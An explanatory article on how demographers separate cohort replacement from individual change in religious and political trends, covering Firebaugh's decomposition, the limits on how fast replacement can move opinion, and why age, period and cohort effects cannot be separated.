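# Cohort replacement and individual defection in religious and political change

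## Two ways a population changes its religion or its party

A society can become less religious, or shift from one political party to another, through cohort replacement or individual defection. In cohort replacement, older people die and younger people who grew up in a different culture take their place, so the average shifts even if no adult changes their mind. In individual defection, people give up their religion or party. Sociologists, demographers and political scientists try to measure how much each process contributes to a trend, because either one can produce the same overall change.

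The unit of analysis is the birth cohort, a group of people born in the same span of years, say 1951 to 1960, whom researchers follow as they age. Birth is the usual starting event, but Carter's *Cohorts* also lists groups who married, started school or migrated at about the same time. Within-cohort change is the change in a cohort's average between two dates, whatever its cause. Defection and conversion can both cause it, and so can death, if the religious members of a cohort outlive the rest.

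### An invented example

In a hypothetical population of 100 adults, 70 are religious. Ten years later there are still 100 adults, but 60 are religious. In between, 20 adults died and 20 young people reached adulthood. At least three different histories fit these figures.

| | Religious at the start | Religious among the 20 who died | Religious among the 20 newcomers | Adults who left religion | Adults who joined | Religious at the end |
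|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement alone | 70 | 18 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| One-way defection | 70 | 14 | 14 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Two-way movement | 70 | 14 | 14 | 30 | 20 | 60 |

Under replacement alone, no individual changes. The decline of ten occurs because 18 religious people die and only 8 religious newcomers enter the population. Under one-way defection, the newcomers are as religious as the people who died, so the whole decline comes from ten adults who left religion. Two-way movement produces the same decline, but far more people switch, some leaving religion and others joining.

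Suppose that the 20 people who died were the oldest. Of the 80 who were adults at both dates, 52 are religious at the start and 52 at the end under replacement alone. In the other two histories, the number falls from 56 to 46, assuming that everyone who left or joined was among the 80. A researcher can see this difference in a repeated cross-section, a survey that puts the same questions to a fresh sample each time, by sorting the answers by year of birth. Such a survey cannot distinguish one-way defection from two-way movement, because the number falls from 56 to 46 in both. For that, a researcher needs a panel survey, which questions the same people each time.

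Those two histories have the same net change but different gross change. Gross change counts everyone who moved in any direction, which is 10 people under one-way defection and 50 under two-way movement. Net change is what remains after opposite moves cancel, and it is 10 in both. Hardy and Willson, in *Cohort Change*, give the example of an elected official who keeps a majority approval rating throughout a term although most voters disapproved at some point in it. The rating stays the same as long as equal numbers switch each way.

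Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* compares the childhood and current religions of people aged 18 to 54 across 117 countries and territories. For every 100 people raised Christian, 17.1 had left Christianity and 5.5 others had joined it, a net loss of 11.6. Buddhism had more movement in both directions but a smaller net loss of 9.8, with 22.1 leaving and 12.3 joining. Among Muslims and Hindus, only about one in 100 had left, and about as many had joined.

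These figures can't be applied directly to the example, because Pew measures change from childhood. Pew counts someone who grew up Christian and stopped believing at 16 as having left. In a survey of adults, the same person first appears at 18 as a non-religious newcomer and so adds to cohort replacement. The overlap could be large, since people who leave a religion mostly do so young. Pew Research Center cites an American survey in which 75 percent of the over-65s who had left their childhood religion had done so by age 30. The amount of "defection" a researcher finds therefore depends partly on the age at which they start counting people as adults.

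### Age, period and cohort effects

A second set of terms sorts differences by their source. Age effects come from how old people are. For example, people may pray more as they near death. Period effects come from events that affect everyone at one time, such as a war or a church scandal. Cohort effects come from when people were born, and they last as people age.

If 70-year-olds are more religious than 25-year-olds in a single survey, the difference could be an age effect or a cohort effect. That survey alone can't show which, because everyone aged 25 in it was born at the same time. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* recommends data covering ideally 50 years or more, so that one can compare people who were 25 in 1980, 2000 and 2020. Even then, the identification problem remains. Age equals survey year minus birth year, so the data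 alone cannot separate the linear effects of all three.

Age and period effects act on people already in the population, so they appear as within-cohort change. Cohort effects change the total through replacement. Suppose that, as under replacement alone, 18 of the 20 people who die each decade are religious and only 8 of the 20 newcomers are, but that ten people also take up religion in middle age each decade. Replacement lowers the number of religious people from 70 to 60, and the conversions bring it back to 70. Every survey would show that the old were far more religious than the young, even though the society was not becoming less religious. Elderly congregations are therefore weak evidence of decline until someone has checked how religious earlier cohorts were when they were young.

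### Mannheim and Ryder

The idea that societies change as new generations take over is very old. Lutz (2013), in *Demographic Metabolism*, finds it in pre-Socratic and Confucian philosophy. Most modern work starts from the sociologist Karl Mannheim's essay *The Problem of Generations*, published in German in 1928 and in English in 1952.

Earlier writers asked what would happen if human lives were timed differently. David Hume imagined each generation disappearing all at once as the next appeared, as butterflies do, and concluded that each could then choose its form of government afresh. Auguste Comte thought longer lives would slow progress because the old would hold it back for longer. Mannheim imagined a society in which one generation lives forever and no other follows it. Such a society would lack "fresh contact", his term for a person's encounter with a culture that is new to them. Emigrants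 and social climbers also have fresh contact, but he thought a new generation's was potentially much more radical, because the new attitude arises in different people, who have no earlier outlook to revise. Adults fit each new experience into a framework built from previous ones, and even someone who spends a lifetime fighting the beliefs of their youth still defines their position in relation to those beliefs.

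Mannheim rejected as false the assumption that the young are progressive and the old conservative, pointing to German student associations that were less progressive than the old liberals. He also denied that people of the same age must agree. German youth after 1800 divided into romantic conservatives and liberal rationalists, two "generation units" that reacted in opposite ways to the same events, and an average over both would have described neither. He thought that older people could learn too, and that the faster a society changes, the more open they become to influence from the young. In present terms, this is within-cohort change.

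The demographer Norman Ryder turned these ideas into a research programme in his article *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (published in 1965 and again as a book chapter in 1985). He called the constant replacement of a society's members through birth and death "demographic metabolism", and argued that new cohorts carry social change.

Every cohort arrives knowing nothing of a society's rules, so the society has to teach them or cease to exist in its current form. Each arrival is therefore both a risk to continuity and an opportunity for change. A society of immortals, in a phrase that Lutz quotes from Ryder's 1965 article, "would resemble a stagnant pond". What newcomers learn varies from one cohort to the next because the content of schooling changes, their friends influence them, and they live through different events. Ryder (1968) argues in *Cohort Analysis* that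 people then commit themselves to a spouse, to children and to an occupation, and that each commitment makes it harder to deviate. Flexibility is thus concentrated near the beginning of adult life, and new people provide a society with flexibility that its existing members cannot easily offer. His main example is industrialization, which came about mostly because young adults left farming for the cities, and much less because older workers retrained.

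Ryder added reservations. He wrote that people go on learning new norms throughout life and that no one should dogmatically ignore their capacity to rethink. He also said that demographic metabolism makes change possible but doesn't guarantee that the change is for the better. Lutz goes further and rejects the comparison of an immortal society to a pond, because even immortals could change their society if adults can keep learning. For Lutz, how persistent a trait is depends on the trait. A person's highest level of schooling is fixed after a certain age almost by definition, but researchers have to find out how persistent other traits are. Religion and party loyalty are among those other traits, so researchers have to measure the importance of replacement in each case rather than infer it from the theory.

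Ryder's practical case for sorting data by cohort is harder to dispute. In *Cohort Analysis* he retells a finding about tuberculosis. The age at which deaths from the disease were most common seemed, puzzlingly, to be rising. In 1939 Wade Frost rearranged the death rates by cohort and found that the age pattern had hardly changed from one cohort to the next. The level of the rates had fallen steadily across cohorts, so in any given year older people still had the higher rates of their own cohorts. The puzzle arose because people had read rates from many different cohorts as if they showed how one cohort's risk changed with age. Ryder also made clear that the method measures net change in a group and does not trace the moves of individuals.

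### What replacement leaves unexplained

Cohort replacement is an accounting result. If replacement lowered the total from 70 to 60, then 18 religious people left the population and 8 entered it, but those figures don't explain why only 8 of the 20 newcomers were religious. Religious parents may not have raised their children in the faith, or the children may have been raised in it and dropped it at 15 under the influence of friends or school. Pew Research Center notes that when parents don't pass a religion on, religious change happens without anybody switching, and that there is little cross-national data on how often this occurs. One generation's defection can also contribute to replacement in the next. If a woman leaves her church at 25 and then raises her son without religion, she is a defector, and he will enter the adult population as a non-religious newcomer.

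Differences in births also work through replacement. If religious couples have fewer children than others, the newcomers will be less religious even when every child keeps the parents' beliefs. In most of the world, however, religious couples have more children. Pew Research Center puts fertility in 2010–15 at 3.1 children per woman for Muslims, 2.7 for Christians and 1.7 for the religiously unaffiliated (people who report no religion in surveys). High fertility and a young population account for most of the growth in the number of Muslims. Christians also had more children than the unaffiliated, but still shrank as a share of the world's population because so many left the religion. Differences in death rates also matter, since a group keeps more members when they live longer.

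Migration can change a population's religious makeup without anyone dying or changing their mind. If 17 non-religious immigrants joined the 100 adults in the example, the religious share would immediately fall from 70 percent to just under 60. In Lebanon, the arrival of Syrian refugees raised the Muslim share of the population by 5 percentage points between 2010 and 2020. Lutz counts the Spanish conquest of the Americas as an extreme case, in which newcomers and their offspring replaced people who had died or been driven out.

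### What turns on the answer

The two processes run at different speeds. Replacement can go no faster than older people die and younger people grow up. Suppose that the 100 adults consist of five cohorts of 20, with 18, 15, 14, 12 and 11 religious members from oldest to youngest. The oldest cohort dies each decade, every new cohort has 8 religious members, and nobody ever changes. The total number of religious members then goes from 70 to 60, 53, 47, 43 and 40. It falls for fifty years even though every new cohort is equally religious, and someone who looked only at the total might look for a new cause of decline every decade. Replacement is also predictable because it is slow. Lutz argues that demographers can forecast several decades ahead for traits that stay fixed from early adulthood. Defection has no such timetable. Ten adults can leave within a year of a scandal, and then nobody else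 may leave for twenty years.

Decline by replacement and decline by defection also differ in how they can be reversed. Raising the total in that example from 40 back to 70 by replacement would take another fifty years in which 14 of every 20 newcomers were religious. Ten adults who left in anger at their church could in principle return as soon as the anger passed, and they would still know the prayers, whereas people who never belonged would have to convert. Only a panel survey can settle whether people who leave do return.

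How to preserve a tradition therefore depends on which kind of change is happening. Under replacement alone, a church that concentrates on keeping adult members is working on people who would have stayed anyway, while its losses happen in homes and schools before the age of 18. Under one-way defection, the church needs to find out why adults leave. Under two-way movement, with 30 people leaving and 20 joining, it could stop the decline by cutting departures by a third or by attracting ten more people. A political party losing support faces the same choice between winning back former voters and reaching people who have not yet formed a loyalty.

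## Splitting a trend into replacement and change within cohorts

A researcher who has a repeated cross-section and every respondent's year of birth can estimate how much of a trend came from replacement. The calculation takes two multiplications. Most of the work and potential for error is in deciding what to measure and whom to count, and in checking that the survey didn't change.

### What to measure and whom to count

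Religious affiliation, attendance at services and belief in God don't always decline together. *Is the United States a Counterexample to the Secularization Thesis?* (Voas and Chaves, 2015) describes Canadians born between 1925 and 1934 who gradually stopped attending services but still claimed a religion, a change that a study of affiliation alone would have missed.

The choice of cut-off also affects the results. So few Americans born before 1945 report having no religion that a yes-or-no measure shows hardly any difference between the older cohorts. Voas and Chaves therefore separated people with a strong or somewhat strong affiliation from everyone else. Grouping weak affiliates with the unaffiliated is reasonable because only 8 percent of people with a "not very strong" affiliation attended weekly, compared with 2 percent of those with no religion and 51 percent of the strongly affiliated.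 For attendance, they counted everyone who went at least once a month. A weekly measure would not distinguish someone who cut back from every Sunday to every other Sunday from someone who stopped going.

Party identification (a lasting sense of belonging to a party) and vote can also diverge, since a lifelong Democrat may vote for one Republican and still think of herself as a Democrat. If many people do that in one election, the votes will show a large movement within cohorts and then a return. Researchers can also code party identification in more than one way. The General Social Survey, a repeated cross-section of American adults that began in 1972, offers seven answers, from strong Democrat to strong Republican. *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis* (Fosse and Winship, 2023) converts them into a scale of strength from 0 to 3. This scale suits a study of how attached people are to parties in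 general, but it would be useless for studying how a region changed sides, because a strong Democrat who becomes a strong Republican scores 3 both times.

Analysts often include only people born in the country, because a birth cohort is supposed to contain the same people at each survey, minus those who have died, and immigration adds new ones. If devout immigrants in their thirties arrive, their cohort becomes more religious although nobody already in it has changed. Voas and Chaves compare religiosity to a warm bath in a cold room, which cools even if someone keeps adding hot water. They excluded immigrants in four countries. The British survey had not recorded country of birth until recently, so there they used white respondents as a rough substitute for people born in the country. For the United States they also ran the figures with immigrants included, and the trends barely changed.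 A forecast of how many people will be in church next year should still count immigrants.

They also dropped respondents under 20 or over 84. Few teenagers answer surveys, those who do are unrepresentative, and their religion is often not yet settled. The sample may also be unrepresentative at very old ages.

The width of the cohorts is a compromise between precision and detail. Suppose a survey reaches 1,500 adults spread evenly over ages 20 to 84. A ten-year cohort then has about 230 respondents, and a result of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 6.5 points. With five-year cohorts the margin is about 9 points, and with single birth years about 20. Estimates for narrow cohorts are therefore mostly noise in an ordinary survey, but a ten-year cohort can combine people born in 1946 with people born in 1955, who may have grown up rather differently. Voas and Chaves used ten-year cohorts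 for most countries but five-year cohorts for New Zealand, for which they had census data.

### Checking that the survey stayed the same

A change in a survey question can look like a change in the population. Before 1991, the Australian census asked people to write in their religion. The 1991 form listed the most common denominations with boxes to tick, and the number of Australian-born Presbyterians aged 20 and over was a third higher than in 1986. Voas and Chaves infer that a quarter of the Presbyterians of 1991 were so nominal that they would not or could not have written "Presbyterian" themselves. Other large churches gained less. The cause of another small peak in 2001 is less clear, though 70,500 people entered "Jedi" that year and the statisticians classified them as "undefined" instead of as having no religion.

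Pew Research Center had a harder problem because it changed how it collected answers. Its 2007 and 2014 Religious Landscape Studies used telephone interviewers. In the 2023–24 study, 60 percent of respondents answered online, 37 percent on paper and only 3 percent by phone. People tend to give an interviewer more respectable answers, and they can say "I don't know", which the web and paper forms did not offer. Pew therefore ran a "bridge" survey, described in an appendix to *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off*. It asked 1,519 people the same questions by telephone at about the same time and compared the two sets of answers.

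| Answer | Telephone result minus main survey, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Religiously unaffiliated | −1 |
| Prays at least daily | +3 |
| Attends services at least weekly | +3 |
| Seldom or never attends services | −9 |
| Neither belongs to nor leans toward a party | +14 |

These figures come from Pew Research Center's *2023-24 Religious Landscape Study (RLS-III) Final Bridge Study Topline* (2025). Based on this evidence and earlier tests, Pew treats affiliation and prayer as comparable with the older studies, but not attendance or party identification. Comparing attendance anyway could show a nine-point rise in people who seldom or never attend, caused entirely by the switch from telephone to web and paper. The bridge survey has a margin of error of 3.3 points, so it can't rule out a small effect of the switch on affiliation, but an effect of that size would explain only a small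 part of the 16-point fall in the Christian share between 2007 and 2023–24.

Religion Unplugged's *Why We Don't Really Know What America Believes* reports that Pew's randomly selected respondents and the volunteers in an opt-in panel give noticeably different pictures of American religion, so joining the two series would create a false trend. Falling response rates could also distort trends, but Gummer (2019), in *Assessing Trends and Decomposing Change*, found that nonresponse distorted the mix of cohorts only a little, and by a fairly steady amount, in the American and German general social surveys from 1980 to 2012. That doesn't settle whether religious people are more willing to answer than others in their cohort.

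All these changes tend to affect many cohorts in the same survey, so an analyst who overlooks them will count their effects as change within cohorts. The safest remedies are to run the old and new versions side by side, as Pew did, or to start the series after the change. Voas and Chaves started after the change for New Zealand, where a new answer format in 1986 had produced a substantial rise in people choosing "no religion".

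### One line per cohort

The next step is to plot the percentage who are religious against survey year, with a separate line for each cohort. The invented figures below show three patterns that can appear. Each cell gives the percentage religious in 2000 and then in 2015.

| Pattern | Born in the 1930s | Born in the 1950s | Born in the 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80 → 80 | 65 → 65 | 50 → 50 |
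| Falling | 80 → 72 | 65 → 57 | 50 → 42 |
| Fanning | 80 → 79 | 65 → 59 | 50 → 38 |

When the lines are flat but lie at different heights, the population changes only because the top line ends and a new one starts at the bottom. Voas and Chaves found something close to this in Britain. When the lines fall in parallel at different heights, replacement and within-cohort change both lower the total. If the falling lines lay on top of one another, the cohorts would not differ, and replacement would contribute nothing.

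Fanning lines, which spread apart because the younger cohorts fall faster, are harder to interpret. Voas and Chaves saw some fanning in New Zealand and Canada, and for Canada they give two possible explanations. An event may have affected the young more than the old, or people may generally drop their religion in early adulthood and then stay as they are. The lines should eventually show which is right. If early adulthood is responsible, each cohort will level off as it leaves its twenties, at a different date for each cohort. An outside event would bend several lines in the same year. A new census form can also produce a sudden bend in every line at once, so researchers should check the questionnaire before looking for a social cause.

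In these graphs, Voas and Chaves stretch the vertical axis differently for each country to make the lines easy to tell apart, so a small fall may look steep. They also smooth the survey results by averaging three surveys at a time, which reduces noise but spreads any sudden jump over the neighbouring years.

Trends are hard to judge by eye when a graph shows many cohorts. Fosse and Winship plotted strength of party identification against age, instead of survey year, for 24 five-year cohorts. Strength seemed to rise within cohorts and perhaps to fall from one cohort to the next, but they could not tell by how much from the graph. A statistical model of the same data showed a strong rise within cohorts and a steep decline across them.

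### Firebaugh's decomposition

The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh published a simple way to put numbers on the two parts in 1989. Voas and Chaves give the steps in an appendix. A researcher fits a linear regression, a formula whose slopes match the data as closely as possible:

outcome = constant + *b* × survey year + *c* × birth year + error

The slope *b* is the difference between surveys one year apart among people with the same year of birth. The slope *c* is the difference between people born one year apart who answer the same survey. The two parts of the trend are then:

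- within-cohort change = *b* × the number of years between the first and last survey
- cohort replacement = *c* × the rise in the population's mean birth year

Suppose the outcome is the percentage of people who are religious, *b* is −0.1 point per survey year, and *c* is −0.4 point per birth year. The surveys cover 30 years, during which the mean birth year rises by 27 years. Within-cohort change is −0.1 × 30 = −3.0 points. Replacement is −0.4 × 27 = −10.8 points. The total change is −13.8 points, and replacement accounts for 78 percent of it.

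The mean birth year rises by only 27 years over the 30 years because the mean age also rises by three. The mean birth year is the survey year minus the mean age, so if the adults surveyed in 1990 were 46 on average, their mean birth year was 1944, and if those surveyed in 2020 were 49, theirs was 1971. The population has aged because people live longer or have fewer children, and this has slowed replacement. With a constant mean age, replacement would have lowered the total by 12 points.

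The two parts should add up to roughly the change that the surveys recorded. In Voas and Chaves's models, the sum is typically within a point of that change. Because a single survey can be off by chance, they averaged the first two surveys and the last two before calculating the recorded change. They also halved the weight of American surveys up to 1991, which were annual, so that those years would not count twice as much as later years, when surveys took place every two years.

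Expressing each part as a percentage of the total change makes sense only when both parts have the same sign. If replacement lowers the total by 18 points and within-cohort change raises it by 12, the total falls by 6, and replacement's share of that fall is 300 percent. In such cases, reporting the two parts in points is better.

The method's main attraction is that it does not require separating age, period and cohort effects, but this means that its slopes mix them. *Dissecting the Lexis Table* (Fosse 2023) shows algebraically that the survey-year slope combines age and period effects, while the birth-year slope is the cohort effect minus the age effect. A large replacement part therefore does not prove that cohorts differ permanently. For the stable society in which people take up religion in middle age, the method would give a negative replacement part and a positive within-cohort part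 that cancel each other.

### How fast replacement can go

Replacement has a speed limit, which anyone can work out on paper. Take an adult population of constant size in which a fraction *r* dies each year and the same number of young people reach adulthood. If nobody changes their mind, the average changes each year by

*r* × (percentage among those entering − percentage among those departing)

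If everyone is an adult for 60 years and all cohorts are the same size, *r* is one-sixtieth, or about 1.7 percent a year. In Pew's report, Smith, Cooperman and colleagues (2025) put the share of Christians at 46 percent among Americans aged 18 to 24 and 80 percent among those aged 74 and over. Multiplying this 34-point gap by *r* gives a decline from replacement of a little under 0.6 point a year. The Christian share fell by about a point a year between 2007 and 2023–24, so replacement at that gap was too slow to account for the whole decline. Smith and colleagues also found that every cohort had become less Christian over the period.

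The limit is closely related to Firebaugh's birth-year slope. People entering at 18 and departing at 78 were born 60 years apart, so at −0.4 point per birth year, those entering are 24 points lower. Replacing a sixtieth of the population each year therefore lowers the overall figure by 0.4 point a year. When the average age is constant, the birth-year slope equals the yearly change from replacement.

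Even if everyone leaving the adult population held one view and everyone entering it held the opposite, the maximum gap of 100 points, replacement could move the average by only 1.7 points a year, or by 2 points if 2 percent of adults were replaced annually. A faster trend must include people who changed their minds, unless migration or a change in the survey produced it. A slower trend, however, does not rule out people changing their minds. Burge (2019) reports that American support for abortion on demand rose from 36 percent in the mid-1970s to about 50 percent in 2018, or about a third of a point a year. Replacement alone could produce that rise with a gap of 20 points, but so could individuals changing their minds.

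### Same-sex marriage

American support for same-sex marriage rose faster than the limit for replacement alone. In the General Social Survey, according to Burge, support was 12.4 percent in 1988, 29.6 percent in 2004 and 46.4 percent in 2010. The rise from 1988 to 2004 averaged 1.1 points a year. Replacement alone could have produced that only if newcomers had been about 65 points more supportive than the people who died, even though only about one in eight adults supported same-sex marriage in 1988. From 2004 to 2010 support rose by 2.8 points a year, too fast for replacement alone to explain, however large the gap. Lee and Mutz (2018) cite somewhat different rates from other polls, with a rise of 29 points in 11 years in the NBC News/Wall Street Journal poll and 19 points in 14 years in Pew's. Pew's figure is below the limit but would still require a gap of about 80 points.

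Support for same-sex marriage rose too fast for cohort replacement alone to explain, so many adults must have changed their minds. Decompositions of the trend support this. Baunach (2011) studied the early part of the rise in *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage, 1988–2006*. Her work and several related studies found that change within cohorts contributed much more than replacement, and that this held across age, sex, education and religious groups. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020), which covers 13,483 adults surveyed in 1988 and from 2004 to 2018, attributes the rise mainly to period effects.

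The General Social Survey did not ask about marriage until 1988. To go back further, Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, used an older question about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex. The share answering "not wrong at all" went from 11.8 percent in 1973 to 58.3 percent in 2018. They applied Firebaugh's method to the whole span and to three shorter periods, with these results in percentage points:

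| Period | Actual change | Within cohorts | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +47.0 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

Overall acceptance barely changed until 1991 because more accepting cohorts were replacing less accepting ones while existing cohorts became somewhat less accepting. After that, existing cohorts became more accepting too. Replacement contributed about 0.3 point a year in the earliest period and 0.5 in the latest, always well below the ceiling, while change within cohorts went from −0.3 to +1.3 points a year.

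The figures don't show why people changed their minds. Kranjac and Wagmiller mention several possible reasons, including the reframing of the issue as one of civil rights, the growing number of people who knew someone openly gay, and legalization in Massachusetts and other states. When they controlled for changes in education, religious attendance, political views and other characteristics of the population, the part of the trend attributed to cohort replacement shrank by 46 percent over the full span. Nearly half of the apparent effect of new cohorts was therefore associated with differences such as newer cohorts being better educated or attending church less often.

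Same-sex marriage is an unusual case, but support for legalizing marijuana also rose faster than cohort replacement can produce, at about 2.5 points a year. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data to understand individual belief*, note that it went from roughly 35 percent of American adults in 2006 to nearly 60 percent in less than ten years.

### Where the method fails

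Firebaugh's regression fits straight lines, but opinion often doesn't move in a straight line. Over the whole span from 1973 to 2018, Kranjac and Wagmiller's two parts add up to 44.6 points, against an actual change of 47.0. For 1973 to 1991 they add up to 0.2 points against 3.5, so the model misses nearly all of that small rise. A poor match is a useful warning, but a good match doesn't guarantee that the lines fit, because a cohort that gained ten points and then lost them would have a slope near zero and the sum would still come out right. The regression also gives every cohort the same yearly change, which hides cases where older cohorts stay the same while younger ones fall quickly. It is therefore better to graph the cohorts before running the regression.

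The result also depends on the years chosen. Strong religious affiliation in the United States rose by about ten points in every cohort between roughly 1978 and 1988. If the series starts in 1974, Voas and Chaves get +12.3 points within cohorts and −18.1 from replacement, but if it starts in 1988 they get +2.3 and −11.2. Both results are correct for their periods, but an unlucky choice of period can support a wrong conclusion. This happened in 1991, when Firebaugh and Brian Harley used this method to analyse American church attendance from 1972 to 1989 and concluded that people simply attended more as they aged. Voas and Chaves say that interpretation was plausible at the time but is no longer sustainable after another 25 years of data. Kranjac and Wagmiller responded to this criticism by splitting the series into shorter periods, which helps to reveal turning points, though they concede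 that any choice of dividing lines is arbitrary.

Deaths can change the religious share of a cohort even if no member's religion changes. Suppose that a cohort has 100 members, 60 of them religious, and that over 20 years 14 non-religious and 6 religious members die. Of the 80 who remain, 54 are religious, so the religious share has risen from 60 percent to 67.5 percent. In the regression, this rise counts as within-cohort change, although nobody converted. Emigration can have the same effect, and restricting the sample to the native-born does not correct for it, because that only excludes immigrants.

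Beheim and Baldini (2012) offer a decomposition without this defect. It divides a change in a population's average exactly into terms for reproduction, inheritance, death, migration and individual change. They demonstrated it on simulated field data. Suitable real data are harder to get, because the method requires knowing who died, who moved and what each of them believed, and an ordinary repeated cross-section records none of this.

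The last problem is that a cohort's average can stay steady while many of its members change their minds. Keskintürk and colleagues write the average change in a group as the product of three quantities: the share of people who changed, the average size of their changes, and the balance of direction among them. For a yes-or-no question such as whether someone is religious, every change has the same size, 100 points. Consider the 80 people in the invented population who were adults at both dates. With one-way defection, 10 people leave religion, so the share is 0.125, the balance is −1, and the average falls by 12.5 points. With two-way movement, 30 leave and 20 join, so the share is 0.625 and the balance is −0.2, but the average falls by the same amount. If 30 leave and 30 join, the balance is zero and the average stays the same, although three-quarters of the 80 have changed.

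Voas and Chaves label the within-cohort part "individual change" in their tables. It is a net figure, and they say that gains and losses within a cohort largely balance out. The gross movement can be large. Smith and colleagues found that 35 percent of American adults had switched religion since childhood, though that count includes switches made before adulthood.

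## Why age, period and cohort effects cannot be fully separated

Firebaugh's decomposition estimates how much of a trend came from younger people replacing older ones, but it does not explain why the younger people differ. They may have had a less religious upbringing and stay less religious for life. Or they may be less religious because they are young, and ageing may make people more religious while changes in society make everyone less so. Both explanations can fit the same survey data exactly, however large the sample.

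### The algebra

Suppose that age, period and cohort each affect the percentage of people who are religious, and each in a straight line. An extra year of age adds *a* points, a later survey year adds *p*, and a later year of birth adds *c*:

percentage religious = constant + *a* × age + *p* × survey year + *c* × birth year

(This *c* is the effect of cohort alone, not Firebaugh's birth-year slope.) Age is survey year minus birth year. Substituting that into the formula gives:

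percentage religious = constant + (*a* + *p*) × survey year + (*c* − *a*) × birth year

The data determine *a* + *p*, which is how fast a cohort changes, and *c* − *a*, which is how far apart cohorts are in the same survey. They don't determine the individual slopes, because adding 5 to *a* and *c* and subtracting 5 from *p* gives the same predicted percentage for every person in every year.

Suppose that the surveys show flat cohort lines, with each cohort 0.4 point below the cohort born a year earlier. Then *a* + *p* = 0 and *c* − *a* = −0.4. On a cohort reading, *c* is −0.4 and the other slopes are zero. On an offsetting reading, *c* is zero, ageing adds 0.4 point a year, and the times take 0.4 point a year away. If 60 percent of 40-year-olds were religious in 1980, the percentages are:

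| Born | Cohort reading, 1980 and 2000 | Offsetting reading, 1980 | Offsetting reading, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 68 | 60 + 8 = 68 | 60 + 16 − 8 = 68 |
| 1940 | 60 | 60 | 60 + 8 − 8 = 60 |
| 1960 | 52 | 60 − 8 = 52 | 60 − 8 = 52 |

The two readings also give identical forecasts unless a slope changes. Suppose that whatever was making people less religious each year stopped in 2000. On the offsetting reading, the people born in 1960 would go from 52 percent to 60 percent by 2020, because nothing would cancel the effect of ageing any more. On the cohort reading, neither ageing nor a yearly decline had been affecting them, so they would still be at 52 percent, and the overall percentage would keep falling as they replaced their elders.

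Panel surveys have the same problem. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship 2019) notes that a panel following one cohort shows only *a* + *p*, the combined effect of age and period. *Patterns of change in religious service attendance across the life course* uses data that followed people for up to 34 years, between 1971 and 2005, but they aged as those decades passed, so a change in their attendance could reflect either. *The impossibility of separating age, period and cohort effects* (Bell and Jones 2013) concludes that no model can solve the problem, because it lies in the real-world process rather than in the statistics.

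### What this means for the replacement part

Firebaugh's method gives the same replacement part on both readings, and as accounting that figure is correct.

A decline produced by cohort replacement does not prove that upbringing made the newcomers less religious than the people who died. On the offsetting reading, upbringing makes no difference. The newcomers are less religious than the people who died because they are younger, and less religious than earlier newcomers because the times have changed. The within-cohort part is zero on both readings, so it cannot show whether ageing and period effects are present. A researcher needs some other reason to think that *a* is small before concluding from "replacement produced this decline" that "people grew up less religious".

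### Statistical models that return an answer anyway

Endless combinations of age, period and cohort slopes fit the data equally well, so any method that reports three separate slopes must rely on an assumption to choose among them. In the 1970s and 1980s researchers often assumed that two neighbouring groups had equal effects. One analysis of tuberculosis, for example, assumed the same age effect at 5 to 9 as at 10 to 14. Fosse and Winship explain that even this small assumption fixes all three slopes. Assuming equal effects for a different pair of groups would give different slopes with an identical fit.

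The intrinsic estimator, which Yang, Schulhofer-Wohl and colleagues describe in *The Intrinsic Estimator for Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* (2008), picks the combination whose coefficients are smallest overall, measured by the sum of their squares. Luo (2013), in *Assessing Validity and Application Scope of the Intrinsic Estimator Approach*, worked out what this amounts to. With three age groups, three survey dates, five cohorts and straight-line effects, the estimator gives the right answer only if

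*a* − *p* + 6*c* = 0

Nothing about religion, or most other subjects, suggests that the slopes should satisfy this equation. The equation also changes with the layout of the data. Adding a fourth age group turns it into 2.75*a* − *p* + 11.25*c* = 0.

Luo then simulated data with known slopes. When the true slopes for age, period and cohort were 1, 7 and 10, the estimator's average estimates were about −5.75, 13.75 and 3.25, so ageing appeared to lower an outcome that it actually raised. The wrong slopes still give the correct values of *a* + *p* (8) and *c* − *a* (9), so the model's fit did not reveal the error. For the flat cohort lines in the example above, Luo's equation implies estimates of +0.3 for age, −0.3 for period and −0.1 for cohort. The estimator would produce these values whether the cohort reading or the offsetting reading was true, and they would be wrong in either case.

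Luo (2016), in *The Sensitivity of the Intrinsic Estimator to Coding Schemes*, also raised the concern that the results depend on how the analyst codes the categories. The estimator's developers replied in *Playing with the Rules and Making Misleading Statements*. The dispute is partly about the meaning of "unbiased". According to Luo, the developers mean that the estimator is right on average about the part of the answer that the data determine, whereas many users think it is right about the true slopes. Two of the developers, Yang and Land, wrote in 2013 that the estimator's objective is "not to estimate the unidentifiable regression coefficient vector". The misunderstanding persists in *Spatial-temporal characteristics and prediction of ischemic heart disease burden*, from October 2025, which credits the estimator with unbiased estimates that need no external assumptions.

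Yang and Land also proposed a cross-classified multilevel model in 2006. It fits a smooth curve for age but treats each survey year and each cohort as a separate context, with its own random departure from the average. Because the model has no slopes for period or cohort, software can estimate it. Bell and Jones (2014), in *Another 'futile quest'?*, tested it on simulated surveys of 20,000 people aged 20 to 60. They built in an age slope of 0.1, a cohort slope of 0.1 and no period trend. The model estimated a period trend of 0.1 and no trend in age or cohort, even though they had started the estimation from the true values.

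Grouping the cohorts into five-year bands, a common remedy, made the model's estimates less predictable. In some runs they were −0.2 for age, −0.2 for cohort and +0.3 for period. The estimates were close to the true values only when the bands matched the ones used to create the data, and with real data nobody knows where such bands begin and end. The model worked when periods and cohorts varied randomly without any trend, but researchers who study religious decline want to measure trends.

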